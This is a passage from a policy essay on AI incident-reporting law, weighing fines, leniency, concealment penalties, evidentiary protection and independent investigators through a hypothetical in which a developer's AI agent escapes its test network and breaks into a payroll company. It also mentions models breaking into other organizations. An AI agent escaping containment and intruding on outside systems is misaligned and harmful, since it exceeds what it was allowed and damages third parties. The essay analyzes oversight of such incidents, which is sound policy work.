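| Rules | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine either way | 72 | 21.6 | No |
| Discount only | 42 | 21.6 | No |
| Concealment penalty only | 72 | 51.6 | No |
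| Discount and concealment penalty | 42 | 51.6 | Yes |

Here, the discount and the penalty work only together, and they need about a one-in-four chance of discovery. If the chance were one in ten, the concealment penalty would have to rise to nearly $350 million, so the regime still depends on audits, whistleblowers and good records.

Critics of leniency worry that a company could escape punishment by confessing to the same fault every year. The regulator could refuse the discount to a developer that reports a second break-in with the same cause within five years. But reporting would then cost $72 million again, and the developer would hide the second break-in unless the law also doubled the concealment penalty for repeat offenses, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $81.6 million. The rule should apply only to repeated causes, because a developer that discovers a different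 problem every year may be looking harder than its competitors.

The scale also has to give a company that missed the deadline a reason to still come forward, which the FRONTIER Act's daily fines fail to do. In the payroll example, a regulator could take 60% off the punitive part for a company that confesses late but before anyone finds out, and waive the concealment penalty. Confessing late would then cost $48 million, which is still less than staying silent, and reporting promptly would cost less than either.

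A fine on a company may not deter the person who decides whether to hide something. Federal officials were already investigating Uber's security when hackers stole data on 57 million of its riders and drivers in 2016. The company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years of probation. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states.

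### What should leniency exclude?

The FAA and the EPA deny leniency for reckless or deliberate conduct, and an AI law could do the same. In the payroll case, dropping the second check looks like a risky habit, so the developer would get its discount. It would lose the discount if managers had recklessly ignored an earlier escape.

An airline that misjudges how an official will view its conduct loses both its leniency and the protection for its report. AI developers often can't predict that judgment, so a better rule for them would separate the discount from the use restriction. A reckless developer would lose the discount, but officials still couldn't use its honest report against it. It would lose both only if its report was false. The doubled concealment penalty would also need to apply to reckless developers, because without a discount they have the same reason as repeat offenders to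 stay silent.

Antitrust law offers a way to reduce the uncertainty. A company that suspects it has joined a cartel can ask the US Justice Department for a "marker", which holds its place in line for leniency while it investigates. An AI developer could likewise secure its penalty discount with a two-line notice, then take a few weeks to find out what happened. This would also address the Frontier Model Forum's objection that short deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports.

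### Can anyone use the report in court?

American law protects reports of cyberattacks and reports of medical errors in different ways. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in important industries to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that puts this duty into effect. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals voluntarily send information about errors to patient safety organizations, which analyze it and advise the hospitals.

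| | Cybersecurity reports | Patient safety information |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | The report, and documents created solely to prepare it | A hospital's safety reports, analysis and deliberations, if it prepares them for this system |
| What stays available | Logs, emails and other records | Medical records and other original records |
| Use by regulators | They generally can't punish a company using information they have only from its report | They generally can't use it at all |
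| Use in lawsuits | Barred | Barred |
| Main exceptions | Information that CISA had to obtain by subpoena | Some evidence of crimes, and records the hospital must keep for other purposes |

The cybersecurity law gives companies a reason to report before CISA asks. If a company ignores CISA's questions and receives a subpoena, CISA may give its answers to prosecutors and regulators, who can use them against the company. The patient safety law protects more of a hospital's internal analysis, but hospitals have been tempted to apply it too broadly. In 2017, Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the law's privilege to withhold error reports that state law required it to make.

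The difference would matter after the payroll break-in. Neither approach would shield the network logs or the message in which a manager cancelled the second check. But suppose the developer's engineers then write a frank study of why the agent escaped, mainly to help fix the problem. The payroll company could demand that study under the cybersecurity approach, because the engineers didn't write it solely for the government, but not under the patient safety approach.

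The broader protection is probably better for studies of causes, since lawyers already tell cyberattack investigators to write less down. It would need to come with a strict duty to preserve the logs, so that a company couldn't hide the facts along with the analysis.

A rule that protected everything learned from a report would be too broad. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who force a witness to testify under immunity can't use the testimony or any evidence derived from it. In 1990, an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because witnesses against him might have drawn on his immunized testimony to Congress. A developer with that protection could report everything early and then argue that all the later evidence came from its report. The FAA makes pilots a similar promise about reports to NASA, but losing a case against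 one pilot matters far less than losing one against a developer.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, as Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect companies much as the FAA protects pilots. No government could use a report's contents to regulate or punish the developer that sent it, except that the Commerce Department could use them to enforce the reporting duty itself. No party to a lawsuit could demand the report or use it as evidence against the developer. Agencies could still use it to prevent a danger, so a report might lead to restrictions on a model. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill gives the impression that the Commerce Department would have a broader power to punish developers using their reports.

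The bill's weak point is a clause that preserves liability if someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report". If officials read about the payroll break-in and then subpoena the logs, a developer could argue that they didn't obtain the logs independently. A clearer rule would let a report start an inquiry but not serve as evidence in it.

Victims might lose a remedy if courts can't see the developer's report. But the payroll company would lose much more if it never learned of the break-in. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't learned of theirs. The payroll company should therefore receive prompt notice, which SAFE would require, and keep its right to demand the logs. SAFE members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. With the notice and the logs, the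 payroll company could usually prove its case without the developer's report.

### Who should investigate?

An investigator who works for the regulator may have to investigate their own employer. The NTSB opened in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 law made it fully independent, because the department's own rules or inspections may contribute to an accident. After the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB could examine the FAA's response to years of warnings as freely as the pilots' actions. It can subpoena documents, and the Transportation Secretary must respond to its recommendations within 90 days, though the department doesn't have to follow them.

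The Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work on cyberattacks. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security filled it with officials and experts from private companies. Its best-known report, published in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and had an inadequate security culture. Microsoft had also published an inaccurate explanation of the attack and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

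The board's reports had been useful, but it couldn't subpoena anyone, and because no statute guaranteed its existence, the department could end it with a memo. In January 2025, as the Trump administration took office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published its findings.

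A statute offers better, though incomplete, protection. In May 2025, President Trump fired the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, but the NTSB kept its powers and continued its investigations.

An AI investigator would need similar powers and its own budget. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had neither, and OpenAI limited what they could study. But many people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some will hope to work there again. Investigators and officials who talk to the same five developers every week may also become too sympathetic to them, as the FAA supervisor did with Southwest. One protection is for the investigator to examine how the reporting office handled earlier warnings and publish the findings.

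Under the FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, a private organization that verifies a developer's safety could lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately safe. It would keep the license if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make. An inspector would therefore risk its own business by overlooking problems to stay on good terms with a developer.

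### What should everyone else learn?

NASA hides the names of pilots who report, while the NTSB names airlines and manufacturers. With so few AI developers, a reasonable compromise is to publish the cause and repair quickly, but name the developer only after an investigation of a serious incident. Other developers could learn from the payroll case, without knowing who had left a connection open, that test networks should block outside connections automatically.

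SAFE would go further and publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems. This would be more useful than an annual count of incidents, which is all that the American state laws promise the public. Some details would have to wait, since describing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Officials should set a date for reviewing whether to publish those details, or they may never do so.

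Kolt and colleagues would share safety information only with independent experts and with developers that contribute some themselves. That rewards companies for joining, but a careless developer outside the scheme won't hear about a danger it is about to recreate. Urgent warnings should go to every developer, even if only contributors receive the full analysis.

Published lessons are of little use if nobody acts on them, so Kara wants someone to check that developers carry out their repairs. The FAA makes a similar check before it closes an airline's disclosure.

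### One escape with three endings

Suppose a law combines the choices above. Developers report to an office that can't fine them, and that office tells a separate enforcement agency that an incident has occurred. The agency can demand the logs, but can't use an honest report as evidence. Hiding a break-in costs an extra 0.5% of annual revenue, and giving a false account costs an extra 1%, which is $200 million for this developer.

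**The developer reports within two days.** It sends the office a short notice, in which it admits that the team had dropped the second check, and warns the payroll company. The agency proves the lapse from the logs and imposes the reduced fine of $12 million. The payroll company can't use the report in a lawsuit, but it can demand the logs and claim the cost of checking its systems.

**The developer hides the escape.** Five months later, the payroll company finds traces of the agent and works out whose it was. The agency subpoenas the logs and finds messages in which managers agreed to keep quiet. There is no report to protect. The agency can use all these records, and it fines the developer $142 million.

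**The developer gives a false account.** Two days after the escape, it reports that the agent never left the test network. The payroll company later finds the traces and reports them, and the office notices that the accounts conflict. The developer loses its protection, so the agency and the payroll company can use the false report as evidence. The fine is $242 million, and prosecutors can charge employees who knowingly lied. (If the developer had made an honest mistake and corrected it promptly, it would have kept both the discount and the protection.)

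| | Savings returned | Punitive part | Concealment penalty | Total fine | Can others use the report as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, honest report | $2 million | $10 million | None | $12 million | No |
| Silence | $2 million | $40 million | $100 million | $142 million | No report exists |
| False report | $2 million | $40 million | $200 million | $242 million | Yes |

A false report has to carry a higher penalty than silence because it can stop officials from looking. Suppose it lowers the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.2. If lying carried the same penalty as silence, it would cost the developer $34.4 million on average, less than the $42 million cost of an honest report. With the higher penalty, lying costs $54.4 million on average.

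These fines work only while the other costs of disclosure stay below about $44 million. If the developer expected to lose $200 million in business, an honest report would cost it $212 million, while staying silent would cost about $103 million on average. An order to stop using an important model could easily cost that much. The regulator would then have to make discovery much more likely, or raise the concealment penalty to more than $460 million.
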